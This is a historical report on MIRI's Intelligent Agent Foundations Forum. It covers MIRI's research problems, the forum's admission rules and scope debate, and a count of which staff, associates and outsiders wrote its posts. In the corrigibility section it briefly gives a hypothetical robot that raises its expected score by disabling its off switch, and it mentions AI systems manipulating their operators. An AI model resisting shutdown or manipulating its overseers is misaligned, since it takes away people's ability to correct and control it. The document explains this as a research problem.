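# Who posted on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2014 to 2018, and what changed when the Alignment Forum replaced it

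## MIRI, its research problems and the people around it in 2014

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a small website for mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built the site in late 2014 and ran it until 2018, when a larger site called the Alignment Forum replaced it. Some of the people who posted there worked for MIRI and others elsewhere, and several took jobs at MIRI while the forum was running.

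The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's founding to July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it put much of its effort into publicity, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it cut back on outreach and turned to technical, mathematical research.

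*An Astounding Year*, a MIRI essay from the summer of 2015, estimated that fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time a year earlier. At the end of 2014, MIRI's research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein (who had joined that March) and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer. Almost anyone else who wanted to work on MIRI's problems had to do it alongside a degree or another job.

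### Why mathematics

MIRI's programme, which it called agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and keep its goals. Soares was the main author of the research agenda, which MIRI released in late 2014 and early 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described the aim as finding foundations that would still work when a machine could out-think its developers and could modify itself or build successors.

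No such machine existed in 2014, so researchers could test safety methods only on weaker systems. A method that worked there might fail in a more capable system facing decisions unlike anything in its training data. MIRI's researchers therefore often began by assuming unlimited computing power and asking how to build a safe system with it. They reasoned that if nobody could answer that question, there was little hope of answering the harder one about real computers. Jessica Taylor, who joined the staff in 2015, later described the typical MIRI question as "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?"

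The theory-first approach had critics from the start. When MIRI announced the forum to a wider public in March 2015, one reader objected that real AI would probably be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques, and that a proof about an idealised reasoner might have no bearing on it. Defenders of the approach pointed out that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The same reader replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine nearly a century before Turing. Another reader saw advances in AI and machine learning on the forum's list of off-topic subjects and declined to take part.

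The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, also had doubts. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but published reviews that MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) called "generally quite critical", with reservations about the agent foundations agenda in particular. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that about half of its research effort would go to a second agenda, led by Taylor, on systems resembling present-day machine learning. Soares said this agenda came from new researchers bringing their own views of the problem, and that MIRI's strategy had not changed much.

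### The six problems

In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) sorted the agent foundations agenda under three headings. "High reliability" covered decision theory, logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and Vingean reflection. "Error tolerance" covered corrigibility, and "value specification" covered value learning.

Decision theory is about what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. The usual advice, to pick the action with the best consequences, is harder to apply when other agents can read or copy the agent's program. If two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, each would gain by defecting whatever the other did, but they are bound to make the same move, and both do better if they cooperate. To compare the two moves, a program has to work out what would happen if it defected, even if it is a mathematical fact about its code that it cooperates. MIRI's researchers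 called such suppositions logical counterfactuals, but had no satisfactory theory of them.

Logical uncertainty arises when a question has a definite answer that the reasoner has not had time to compute. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer does. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities before the computation is finished. For example, if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add to no more than 1. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should also come to expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof that they occur equally often.

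Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Standard mathematical models of an ideal learner place it outside its environment. The learner receives observations and outputs actions, but nothing in the environment can otherwise affect it. Such a learner could study falling anvils for years and still be unable to represent the fact that an anvil landing on its processor would stop it from thinking.

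Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, concerns reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. A chess player can be confident that a stronger program will win without being able to predict its moves, and MIRI wanted an AI system to have that kind of justified confidence in a successor it was about to build. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. For any consistent mathematical theory T that includes arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S itself. T therefore cannot prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for every S, because proving it for 0 = 1 would mean that T also proves 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in T, and insists on proving that its successor's conclusions are true, can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory but not one that uses T. The theories therefore get weaker over many generations.

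Corrigibility means that a system lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Say a robot scores 1 point for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will stop it halfway. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The designers could award points for being switched off, but too many would give the robot a reason to press the switch itself.

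Value learning is the attempt to have a system learn what people want, instead of having a programmer write out its goal in full. This is difficult because behaviour is an ambiguous guide to values. In the argument over the forum's launch, the critic of MIRI's theory-first approach brought up advertising software that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Their clicks are poor evidence of what they would want on reflection.

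Of the six problems, MIRI gave corrigibility middling priority and value learning low priority in 2015. The work needed no laboratory or large computer, so a student with a good grounding in logic could in principle contribute from anywhere, but a newcomer also had to find the people already working on it.

### An email list and a group blog

Much of the earlier discussion had taken place on a closed email list about decision theory and on LessWrong, a public group blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Many people belonged to both. One LessWrong reader complained that the list had drawn attention away from the blog.

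Outsiders sometimes saw a sample of what was on the list. A LessWrong post titled *Example decision theory problem*, written for readers curious about the list, gave a puzzle that the philosopher Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010. It builds on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. In Drescher's version, the player has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and after doing so regards the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty, whereas a player without the extra computing power might have won the million.

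Others also wanted a separate place for this work, and in May 2014 a LessWrong user set up a Google group for technical discussion of "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI. The post *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* listed decision theory, logical uncertainty and naturalized induction among the group's topics. It invited anyone interested, including people at MIRI and those who attended MIRI's workshops. When asked why the discussion should leave LessWrong, the organiser said there had been little of it there lately.

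MIRI's own site followed at the end of the year. Fallenstein's welcome post credited Vladimir Slepnev with the initial impetus and Elliott Jin with helping to create it. The site still had no settled name in December 2014, and Fallenstein asked readers for suggestions. One early commenter warned against expecting fast discussion, since mathematical proposals take a long time to write and digest, and urged authors not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be reading.

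When MIRI opened the forum to more contributors in March 2015, it explained why it wanted a separate site. It had been sending academics to LessWrong to read about decision theory, and they had wondered why the same site carried discussions of polyamory, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and Harry Potter. Harry Potter came up because Yudkowsky had written a long piece of fan fiction about him to teach reasoning. MIRI wanted a site with a narrower focus that new contributors could find and join directly, which they could not do with a closed email list.

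### Who counts as an outsider

The forum's authors varied in their ties to MIRI, and any count of each group depends on how the groups are defined. In this report, a staff author is someone MIRI employed on the day a post appeared. An affiliated outside author was not employed by MIRI then but had some tie to it, for example as a research associate, contractor or workshop participant. An unaffiliated author had no formal tie.

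Research associates are the main complication in classifying authors. Before 2015 they were mostly unpaid collaborators. After its summer fundraiser that year, MIRI began paying associates, who were researchers based at other institutions and spent significant time on MIRI's projects. This report counts paid associates as affiliated outside authors because they were closer to MIRI than strangers who sent in proofs, but were still based elsewhere.

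The date matters because MIRI recruited people who were already working on its problems. Scott Garrabrant is the clearest example. At the end of August 2015 he was finishing a mathematics doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) praised the "large number of new technical results" he had been posting on the IAFF. He did not become a full-time MIRI researcher until that December, according to MIRI's newsletter (2015). Classifying him by his later job would credit those earlier results to MIRI's staff and overstate their share of the forum's work.

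| Person | Base outside MIRI | Tie to MIRI without a staff job | Joined MIRI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Stanford, master's student | Worked with MIRI in her spare time | 1 August 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | UCLA, doctoral student | Summer fellow, then research associate, 2015 | December 2015 |
| Abram Demski | University of Southern California, doctoral student | Research associate | 2017 |
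| Vanessa Kosoy | Epicycle Technologies | Research associate | Did not join |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Research associate | Did not join |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley, later OpenAI | Collaborator and co-author | Did not join |

Demski's start date at MIRI is the least certain. In August 2016 MIRI reported that he had accepted a research post and planned to start in late 2016 or early 2017, after finishing his doctorate. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists him among that year's hires. He was probably not yet on staff in spring 2017, because MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) named only Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff as recent research hires and mentioned other prospective hires. He therefore wrote his 2016 posts as an affiliated outside author, but for some of his 2017 posts it is unclear whether he had joined the staff.

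Eisenstat had made the same move. When MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired him from Google, it listed work he had already done with the institute. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another early IAFF author, was a research associate in 2015 and joined the staff in June 2017, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Each such hire turned an active outside contributor into a staff member, so the outside share of posts could fall even if everyone kept writing as before.

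Staff jobs also ended. MIRI reported that the researchers on its machine learning agenda, which Taylor had led, moved on to other projects during 2017. Her starting date is therefore not enough to classify her late posts on the forum.

Kosoy and Armstrong are easier to classify than Christiano, a borderline case, since both remained associates with jobs elsewhere. *Researchers in value alignment theory* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2016) placed Christiano at UC Berkeley, and by that October he was at OpenAI. Rice (2024), who runs a database of people in the field, lists MIRI among Christiano's organisations but gives no role or date. Christiano had written a paper with Fallenstein and Taylor, and in 2016 he spoke at a colloquium series that MIRI helped run. That is enough to count him as an affiliated outside author here, though a definition that required a formal appointment might exclude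 him.

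## Late 2014 to spring 2015: an invited group, then a route in for outsiders

The forum's welcome post went up on 4 November 2014, according to GreaterWrong (2014), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong and Alignment Forum archives. In *Welcome!* (2014), Benya Fallenstein presented the forum as a place for technical research on friendly AI "whether or not it's associated with MIRI". Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. Fallenstein had ideas for reviewing submissions from others, but did not expect to accept any before early 2015.

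MIRI had a practical reason to begin with people who knew the subject. It had a backlog of results it had not written up. The mathematics was often easy to write down, but a stand-alone report also needed an explanation of why the problem mattered, which took much longer to write. Readers who already shared MIRI's background assumptions did not need that explanation.

Fallenstein planned to cover four topics in the first two weeks. The first was a model of ideal reasoners in a world that contains others like them. The second was a repair to "utility indifference", Stuart Armstrong's proposal for removing an AI system's incentive to resist or provoke changes to its goals. The third was a result about updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. No decision theory succeeds on every fair problem, but a version of UDT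 that searches for proofs would succeed on any provably fair problem if it could search far enough. The fourth was an idea for a system that predicts the world but gains nothing by manipulating its operators into being more predictable.

Fallenstein hoped that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would post occasionally and that people who did not work for MIRI would post too. Yudkowsky and Soares were both busy writing introductory papers. Vladimir Slepnev became one of the site's first authors, having prompted its creation.

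### Who posted before the launch

Patrick LaVictoire wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many of the early users came from the closed email list on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong. When MIRI launched the forum publicly on 18 March 2015, it said that the site had been "privately active for several months". Presumably only posting was private, since the welcome post had promised that anyone could read the forum. The announcement linked to eight existing posts by six people, including three posts by Fallenstein.

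GreaterWrong's archive has posts by three more people: Abram Demski in November 2014, and Jessica Taylor and Armstrong in February 2015 (GreaterWrong, 2015).

| Author | A post from before the launch | Date in the archive | In MIRI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?) | 15 November 2014 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Stable self-improvement as a research problem | 17 November 2014 | Yes |
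| Abram Demski | Approximability | 17 November 2014 | No |
| Nate Soares | Why conditioning on "the agent takes action a" isn't enough | 2 February 2015 | Yes |
| Jessica Taylor | Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria | 6 February 2015 | No |
| Stuart Armstrong | Non-manipulative oracles | 6 February 2015 | No |
| Vladimir Slepnev | Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality | 24 August 2017 (wrong) | Yes |
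| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Uniqueness of UDT for transparent universes | Not checked | Yes |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Modeling goal stability in machine learning | Not checked | Yes |

The evidence is a little weaker for the three people MIRI did not name, because the archive now mixes the forum's posts with LessWrong's. Armstrong wrote for both sites, but Taylor mentioned in March 2015 that he was working on related problems on the forum. All three posts also fit the forum's subject closely.

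At least five of the nine were not on MIRI's staff: Armstrong, Benson-Tilsen, Christiano, Demski and Taylor. Fallenstein therefore got the outside authors hoped for in the welcome post, but all five had some tie to MIRI around that time.

Outsiders also took part in the comments. Under Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), the first of the planned technical posts, Christiano praised the model but feared that few people would follow it in that form. He suggested a presentation closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and worked on with Taylor. Slepnev and Daniel Dewey also commented. In February 2015, Dewey posted a call for proposals on LessWrong for AI safety grants funded by Elon Musk.

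A post's presence in MIRI's launch announcement is better evidence of its age than the date now attached to it. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* is now dated August 2017, more than two years after MIRI linked to it. LaVictoire's opening post is dated 23 March 2015, five days after MIRI quoted from it. Four of Fallenstein's posts are dated to the same minute on 15 November 2014, so either Fallenstein published them together or they acquired that time later.

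### How a newcomer could get in

Shortly before the launch, the organisers drafted rules for admitting new contributors and asked existing members to comment. They wanted outsiders to be able to watch a high-quality conversation and gradually join it. A newcomer's progress would depend partly on likes, which only members could give, and partly on the administrators.

Suppose a doctoral student in logic, with no tie to MIRI, has proved a small theorem about programs that cooperate with each other. Under the draft rules, her route into the forum would have gone like this:

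1. She publishes the proof somewhere else, such as her own blog, because she cannot yet write a post on the forum.
2. She logs in to the forum with a Facebook account and submits a title and a link. Only she and the members can see the entry.
3. One member likes it. Members can now reply, and one of them points out a gap in the proof, but the public still sees nothing.
4. A second member likes it. The link and the member's reply become public.
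5. She writes a comment explaining how to close the gap. As a non-member's contribution, her comment starts out hidden and needs two likes of its own.
6. After she has linked to some good original work, the administrators give her full rights. She can then post and comment directly, and her likes can help to make the next newcomer's link public.

The draft did not specify how much work the last step required. The wording was "a few links" to good content in one passage and only "some good original content" in another. The organisers also hoped to let members recommend new members, which might have shortened the route for someone a member already knew.

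The model for this was MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Two of its founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, advised the organisers. MathOverflow gives users more privileges as they earn points from other users' votes, and the forum borrowed the idea of tiers, along with an expectation of firm moderation. It took the practice of submitting a link with a title from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss articles. The forum was stricter about newcomers than MathOverflow, where a stranger can ask a question straight away. Strangers to the forum could not write posts there, and no number of likes led automatically to membership.

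Some of these rules were certainly applied. In the discussion under LaVictoire's *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the announcement on LessWrong, one user reported that a link had become visible to everyone after two likes, but that the user's own reply to a comment on it was still hidden from anyone not logged in. The user found this confusing and suggested showing a poster's replies once the link was public. The user also thought that hiding all comments by newcomers might be "a little too discouraging".

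Facebook was the only way to log in at first, according to the same discussion. The project was short of developers' time, and requiring a Facebook login was one of the simpler ways to keep out automated spam. A reader in Oxford objected that many productive people there had chosen not to have Facebook accounts, and called a Google login "an immediate necessity". The person who replied agreed that it was a high priority.

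There is less evidence for the rule that members could reply after a single like. An organiser added it in a comment on the draft, and the launch discussion does not mention it. The discussion also includes no example of someone moving from posting links to full membership, which is unsurprising so soon after the opening.

Vanessa Kosoy published "Identity and quining in UDT" on LessWrong under the name Squark on 17 March 2015, according to GreaterWrong. A link to it, her first contribution to the forum, appeared only two days later. On 22 March, Kaj Sotala followed with a link to a document about a corrigible AI system that could make clones of itself, according to GreaterWrong. A link does not prove that its author lacked full rights, because LaVictoire, who was helping to run the forum, linked to an off-site document of his own the same day.

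### What people could write about

LaVictoire's opening post listed the six problems on MIRI's agenda, with "reflective world-models" in place of naturalized induction. LaVictoire also welcomed groundwork for self-modifying agents, work on the abstract properties of goal systems, and theoretical or computational models simple enough to analyse. Anything else "directly connected to MIRI's research mission" was on topic.

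The final version of the off-topic list covered general advances in AI and machine learning, general mathematical logic, general philosophy of mind and general futurism. It also covered existential risks, human rationality, "non-technical philosophizing" and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Moderators could close discussions on these subjects unless the author applied them directly to something more relevant. A new theorem in logic, for example, could be on topic only if it helped with a problem such as an agent's trust in its successor.

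The list also excluded most discussion of whether MIRI's work was worth doing. One supporter of effective altruism took the risk from superintelligence seriously but doubted that MIRI could make progress on it. The supporter asked, partly on behalf of friends who might become donors, where to raise such questions now, and worried that MIRI's staff would disappear from LessWrong. The supporter was told that LessWrong was still the right place and that some of the forum's more digestible work would appear there too.

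In the week of the launch, three contributors wrote digests of earlier work to help newcomers catch up on the technical subjects. LaVictoire covered UDT and the logic of provability, Taylor covered reflective oracles (a device for modelling agents that reason about one another), and Fallenstein covered corrigibility in *Forum Digest* (2015). MIRI then pointed readers to all three in its *April 2015 newsletter*.

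### The argument over machine learning

The off-topic list was originally worded more harshly, and readers argued about it as soon as LaVictoire announced the forum on LessWrong. In *New forum for MIRI research*, they picked out two items, "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" and "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically".

The second item was easier to fix. One reader pointed out that its wording seemed to forbid informal examples, which researchers often work through before they know how to state a problem mathematically. The wording might also encourage "cargo cult formalization", or mathematical notation with little substance. Another reader noted that it would exclude OpenCog, an AI project without a single underlying formal model, even if someone had experimental data to discuss. LaVictoire had wanted to allow partly formal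 work but keep out purely verbal philosophy, and asked for better wording.

The exclusion of machine learning caused a deeper disagreement. One reader accepted that the forum should be about safety, but thought the wording would put off sympathetic AI researchers. A defender of the list replied that the forum had to focus on groundwork for safety research that would hold up for smarter-than-human AI, and that people could discuss the latest techniques in plenty of other places. A critic answered that safety research could not develop separately from work on AI itself, and that people had nowhere to discuss practical safety.

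The critic then argued that theory and practice usually advance together. An engineer finds a control method that works well on standard problems, a theorist proves why it works, and the proof suggests improvements. The critic therefore thought MIRI should have been trying to build something like a recommendation system that respected its creators' values. Such a system would be useful immediately, and trying to build it would teach researchers more about the larger problem than working on a problem chosen on theoretical grounds alone.

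The critic was especially dismissive of work based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI was simple to write down but impossible to run, which suggested to the critic that all the difficulty of building intelligent machines lay in the practical details the model left out. The critic also expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, in 10 to 15 years, and thought a theory-first programme would be useless until it was nearly complete.

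Taylor gave the fullest reply, and she agreed to much of what the critic wanted on the forum's scope. She said a post arguing, with reasons, that deep learning could or could not learn human values would "definitely be on topic", as would a small demonstration of value learning like the proposed recommendation system. A report on how well deep learning performed at standard tasks would not be.

Taylor defended MIRI's habit of starting from unlimited computing power. She argued that researchers could design a safe system around Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out, and then ask whether deep learning predicted well enough to replace it. She compared this to ordinary programming, where one can specify what a component should do before deciding how it will do it. The comparison holds only if practical methods are close enough to the ideal ones to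 replace them, which the critic doubted. When Taylor said that AIXI had already led to more practical algorithms, the critic replied that the document she had linked to explained why one of them would not scale to real-world problems.

Taylor thought AGI was "fairly unlikely" within 10 to 15 years, but agreed that partial solutions would be worth having by then. She did not know a good way to produce them and asked whether the critic did. The critic suggested research on confining an AI system, testing how dangerous it was and limiting its ability to manipulate its operators. Taylor thought this was probably useful and said Armstrong was working on some of it on the forum.

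By the end, Taylor and the critic disagreed less about what the forum should accept than about what MIRI should work on first. Taylor said they both thought practical considerations should inform a good deal of safety research, but she saw quite a lot of value in solutions that assumed unlimited computing power, and the critic saw almost none. She later led MIRI's machine learning agenda.

LaVictoire rewrote the list in response to the argument. "Recent advances" in machine learning became "general advances", and a ban on "non-technical philosophizing" replaced the ban on anything that nobody could yet formalise. The new text also explicitly allowed excluded subjects when an author applied them directly to a more relevant one. The draft rules had contained a similar exception, but the wording that readers quoted at the launch did not.

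The revision addressed the complaint about informal work and made room for the kinds of machine learning post Taylor had described, but it did not give the critic a forum for practical safety research. An engineer with a promising technique still had to connect it to MIRI's problems, and anyone who thought those were the wrong problems would have had to argue that elsewhere.

### Which barriers the rules created

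The Facebook login was the most arbitrary barrier, since it had nothing to do with mathematical ability and applied even to established researchers. Newcomers also had to publish elsewhere first. This was a smaller obstacle, because a free blog or a LessWrong post would do, but it meant that their work and the discussion of it could end up on different sites.

The need for two likes could have been a more serious problem, because only members could give them and there were few members at the launch. A link could stay hidden because members thought it was poor or because nobody had found time to check the proof, and the newcomer might not have known which. Members did not face this delay, so the system slowed conversation for the people who most needed feedback.

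The administrators made the final decision on membership and had a good deal of discretion. Because membership required no fixed number of links or likes, they could admit a strong contributor quickly, but newcomers could not tell how close they were to being admitted. The scope rules gave MIRI further influence, because its research mission determined what counted as relevant.

However, the rules did not require a degree, an academic post or any connection to MIRI. Reading was free and needed no account. The code was public, and Fallenstein had invited readers to help improve it. A stranger with a proof on a personal blog could submit it without knowing anyone at the institute, but needed enough background to write something that members would value. This requirement came from the subject as much as from the rules, and the digests made it somewhat easier to meet.

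The complaints don't show how many people these barriers kept out. The off-topic list put off at least one reader, and others disliked the Facebook requirement, but these people may not have had anything to post. Two members had already approved a link from the user who objected to the hidden replies. Other people may have given up without complaining.

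## 2015 to mid-2018: how posts were divided among authors

MIRI published one total for the forum's output. *2015 in review* (Malo 2016) counted 139 top-level posts in 2015 by "MIRI researchers and collaborators", or between two and three a week. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's new chief operating officer, did not say how many posts each person wrote or how many came from employees. His wording also leaves unclear whether the total includes posts by people with no tie to MIRI.

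The shares given here come from a sample of 42 posts counted for this report, taken from six periods between December 2015 and December 2016. MIRI's staff wrote about a quarter of those posts, and its research associates wrote more than half.

### How the count works

GreaterWrong's archive lists posts by date, with each post's title, author, score, number of comments and estimated reading time. The count uses author, subject and score to separate the forum's posts from LessWrong's. Web addresses would be the most reliable way to do this, because the known imported posts (those copied from the IAFF in 2018) have 5bd75cc58225bf0670 in their addresses, but the listings do not show addresses. An Alignment Forum label would not be enough to identify an IAFF post, since some posts written for LessWrong also have one.

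Posts from accounts with names such as IAFF-User-83 were easy to identify as the forum's. Those accounts came from the forum and presumably have such names because nobody had matched them to a LessWrong account. Stuart Armstrong often published the same text on both sites, and the sample includes four such pairs. In each pair, one copy has 0 points and the other has between 5 and 15. The copy with 0 points is counted as the forum's, but Armstrong would get one post per pair either way.

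The count includes a post by Ronny Fernandez on a computable prior, which is probably from the forum. It leaves out three doubtful posts: one by David Krueger from September 2016, a seventh short post by Armstrong from June 2016, and an unsigned post on naturalized induction from December 2016.

| Period | Days | Forum posts | Posts per week | Armstrong's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 December 2015 | 22 | 12 | 3.8 | 0 |
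| 1–13 January 2016 | 13 | 5 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 6–18 June 2016 | 13 | 11 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 20 September–2 October 2016 | 13 | 7 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 17–28 October 2016 | 12 | 5 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 1–16 December 2016 | 16 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

None of these periods is a complete calendar month, and they were not chosen at random. Some imported posts, such as Vladimir Slepnev's early one, also have the wrong date in the archive, so a few of the 42 may belong to other months.

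### Who wrote the 42 posts

| Author | Posts | Share of posts | Reading time (minutes) | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 12 | 29% | 23 | Research associate |
| Scott Garrabrant | 6 | 14% | 7 | Staff |
| Vanessa Kosoy | 6 | 14% | 67 | Research associate |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 3 | 7% | 30 | Research associate |
| Abram Demski | 3 | 7% | 14 | Research associate |
| Jessica Taylor | 3 | 7% | 19 | Staff |
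| IAFF-User-111 | 2 | 5% | 2 | Unknown |
| Seven others | 1 each | 17% together | 15 together | Mixed |

The seven others were Fernandez, Paul Christiano, Patrick LaVictoire, Jan Leike, a user called agilecaveman, IAFF-User-4 and IAFF-User-83. That makes 14 authors, half of whom appear only once.

At least three of the seven authors who appear once in the sample posted more than once on the forum. LaVictoire and Christiano had both posted before the public launch, and GreaterWrong has an earlier link from IAFF-User-83, from July 2015. The other four may have posted only once, but a fuller list might show more posts by some of them.

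The sample also misses people who wrote in other months. Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Slepnev posted before the launch, Kaj Sotala submitted a link soon after it, and Sam Eisenstat posted in July 2015. Two more numbered accounts posted in April 2017. Adding these people and accounts to the sample gives at least 21 names, though a numbered account could belong to someone who also posted under a real name.

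The numbers in the usernames may show how many people registered. IAFF-User-83 had posted by July 2015, IAFF-User-111 by December 2015, and IAFF-User-214 and IAFF-User-228 by April 2017. This order suggests that the site numbered accounts as people registered. If so, it had more than 200 accounts by spring 2017, about ten times the number of names known to have posted. Many of those people may have wanted only to comment or look around, and some accounts may have been spam.

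### Measuring concentration

The top author wrote 29 per cent of the sample, the top three 57 per cent and the top five 71 per cent. These shares ignore how evenly the remaining authors divided their posts. The effective number of authors takes everyone into account. If author *i* wrote a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the posts, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²)

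Suppose four people write ten posts, with one writing seven and the others writing one each. Their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of those shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, and 1 divided by 0.52 gives an effective number of about 1.9 authors. The posts are about as concentrated as if two people had written equal numbers of them. If all four had written the same number of posts, the effective number would be exactly 4.

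The squares of each author's share of the 42 forum posts add up to 254/1,764, or 0.144. The inverse of that sum, 6.9, is the effective number of authors, so posts were about as concentrated among the forum's 14 authors as they would have been among seven equally active ones.

| | December 2015 | 2016 periods | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Authors | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Authors with one post | 4 | 6 | 7 |
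| Top author's share | 17% | 40% | 29% |
| Top three | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Top five | 75% | 80% | 71% |
| Effective number of authors | 7.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Staff share | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| Research associates' share | 42% | 63% | 57% |
| Other affiliated outside authors' share | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| No known tie | 33% | 3% | 12% |

Armstrong accounts for almost all of the apparent increase in concentration in 2016. Without his 12 posts, the effective number for that year is 7.0, nearly the same as for December 2015. He also wrote for the forum in March 2015, when GreaterWrong shows one of his double postings, so a sample from that spring could have made 2015 look more concentrated too.

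Armstrong also posted in bursts. GreaterWrong's listing for June 2016 has at least six of his posts in eight days, none longer than a three-minute read. Without the June period, he, Garrabrant and Kosoy tie at six posts each, or 19 per cent of the remaining 31, while the staff share rises only from 24 to 26 per cent. The finding that staff wrote a minority of the posts is therefore more reliable than any ranking of individual authors.

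### Staff, associates and strangers

Only three of the 14 authors, Garrabrant, Taylor and LaVictoire, were on MIRI's staff, and together they wrote 10 posts, or 24 per cent. MIRI's research team was small. According to Malo, it grew from three people to six during 2015, even though Soares moved to a non-research role. The six were Garrabrant, Taylor, LaVictoire and three people who do not appear in the sample: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Andrew Critch.

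There were about as many research associates, and they posted much more. Besides Garrabrant, Malo named six people who made significant contributions as associates in 2015. Four of them (Armstrong, Benson-Tilsen, Demski and Kosoy) wrote 24 of the 42 posts. The other two, Sotala and Ramana Kumar, wrote none.

The forum therefore looks more open if associates are counted as outsiders. Outsiders then wrote 76 per cent of the posts, compared with 19 per cent if associates are counted as insiders along with employees. MIRI had been paying associates for their time since the summer of 2015, which is a good reason to give the lower figure as well.

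Three of the remaining authors had looser ties to MIRI. Christiano was a collaborator and co-author, and Leike had written a paper with Fallenstein and Taylor. According to GreaterWrong, the user agilecaveman had advertised a MIRIx meeting on LessWrong in December 2015. MIRI sponsored these local workshops, 36 of them in 2015. If these three authors also count as insiders, the outside share is 12 per cent.

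Fernandez and three of the numbered users wrote the five posts that make up that last 12 per cent. The figure is an upper limit on the share of posts by unaffiliated authors in the sample, because some of the unidentified authors may have had ties to MIRI. IAFF-User-4 probably did. If the numbers follow the order of registration, that account was one of the first on the site, when only invited people could post. IAFF-User-83 looks more like an outsider. One of the account's two links led to a page at Queen Mary University of London and the other, according to GreaterWrong's listing for September 2016, to a page at University College London.

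The share of posts by unknown authors was much larger in December 2015 than in 2016, but this is weak evidence that unknown authors gradually stopped posting, because they wrote only four posts in the earlier period and one in the later ones. Two of the four were links with similar titles that IAFF-User-111 posted ten minutes apart, and they may have been a single submission entered twice.

The staff share of posts is between 18 and 24 per cent, depending on when Garrabrant's job began and which doubtful posts belong in the sample. Garrabrant joined the staff in December 2015 and posted on the 11th and 12th of that month. If he had not yet started the job, the staff total drops from 10 posts to 8.

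Classifying people by their later jobs would have a larger effect. In October 2016, MIRI still listed Benson-Tilsen as a research associate, and Demski had not yet started work there. If the six posts they wrote before joining the staff in 2017 were counted as staff posts, the staff share would rise to 38 per cent.

### Did the forum slow down?

MIRI counted 139 posts in 2015, an average of 2.7 a week. In December 2015 the average was 3.8. Either December was a busy month, or MIRI left out posts by people it did not regard as collaborators, or both. Over the 67 days sampled in 2016, the average was 3.1 posts a week. The forum was probably about as busy for much of 2016 as it had been in 2015, but without Armstrong's posts the 2016 average would be 1.9.

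The end of 2016 was quieter. GreaterWrong has no identifiable forum posts for the first week of December and only two for the following week, both by Kosoy. No staff member posted in those 16 days.

One possible explanation is that MIRI's researchers were busy with papers. In its review of 2016, MIRI acknowledged that they had spent less time on research than planned in the middle and later part of the year, partly because writing up results and proposals took so long. Soares called this one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. But results worth a paper could also have been worth a forum post, and a two-week gap may mean very little because the forum's authors posted in bursts.

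The forum was still in use in spring 2017. The archive has at least five probable forum posts from the second half of April and the days just before it. Armstrong wrote two, and Garrabrant, IAFF-User-214 and IAFF-User-228 wrote one each. Two of the five drew long discussions. On GreaterWrong, IAFF-User-214's link, "Where's the first benign agent?", has 15 comments, and a post by Armstrong on one of Christiano's proposals has 14. There may have been more posts that month, and five are too few to estimate each author's share.

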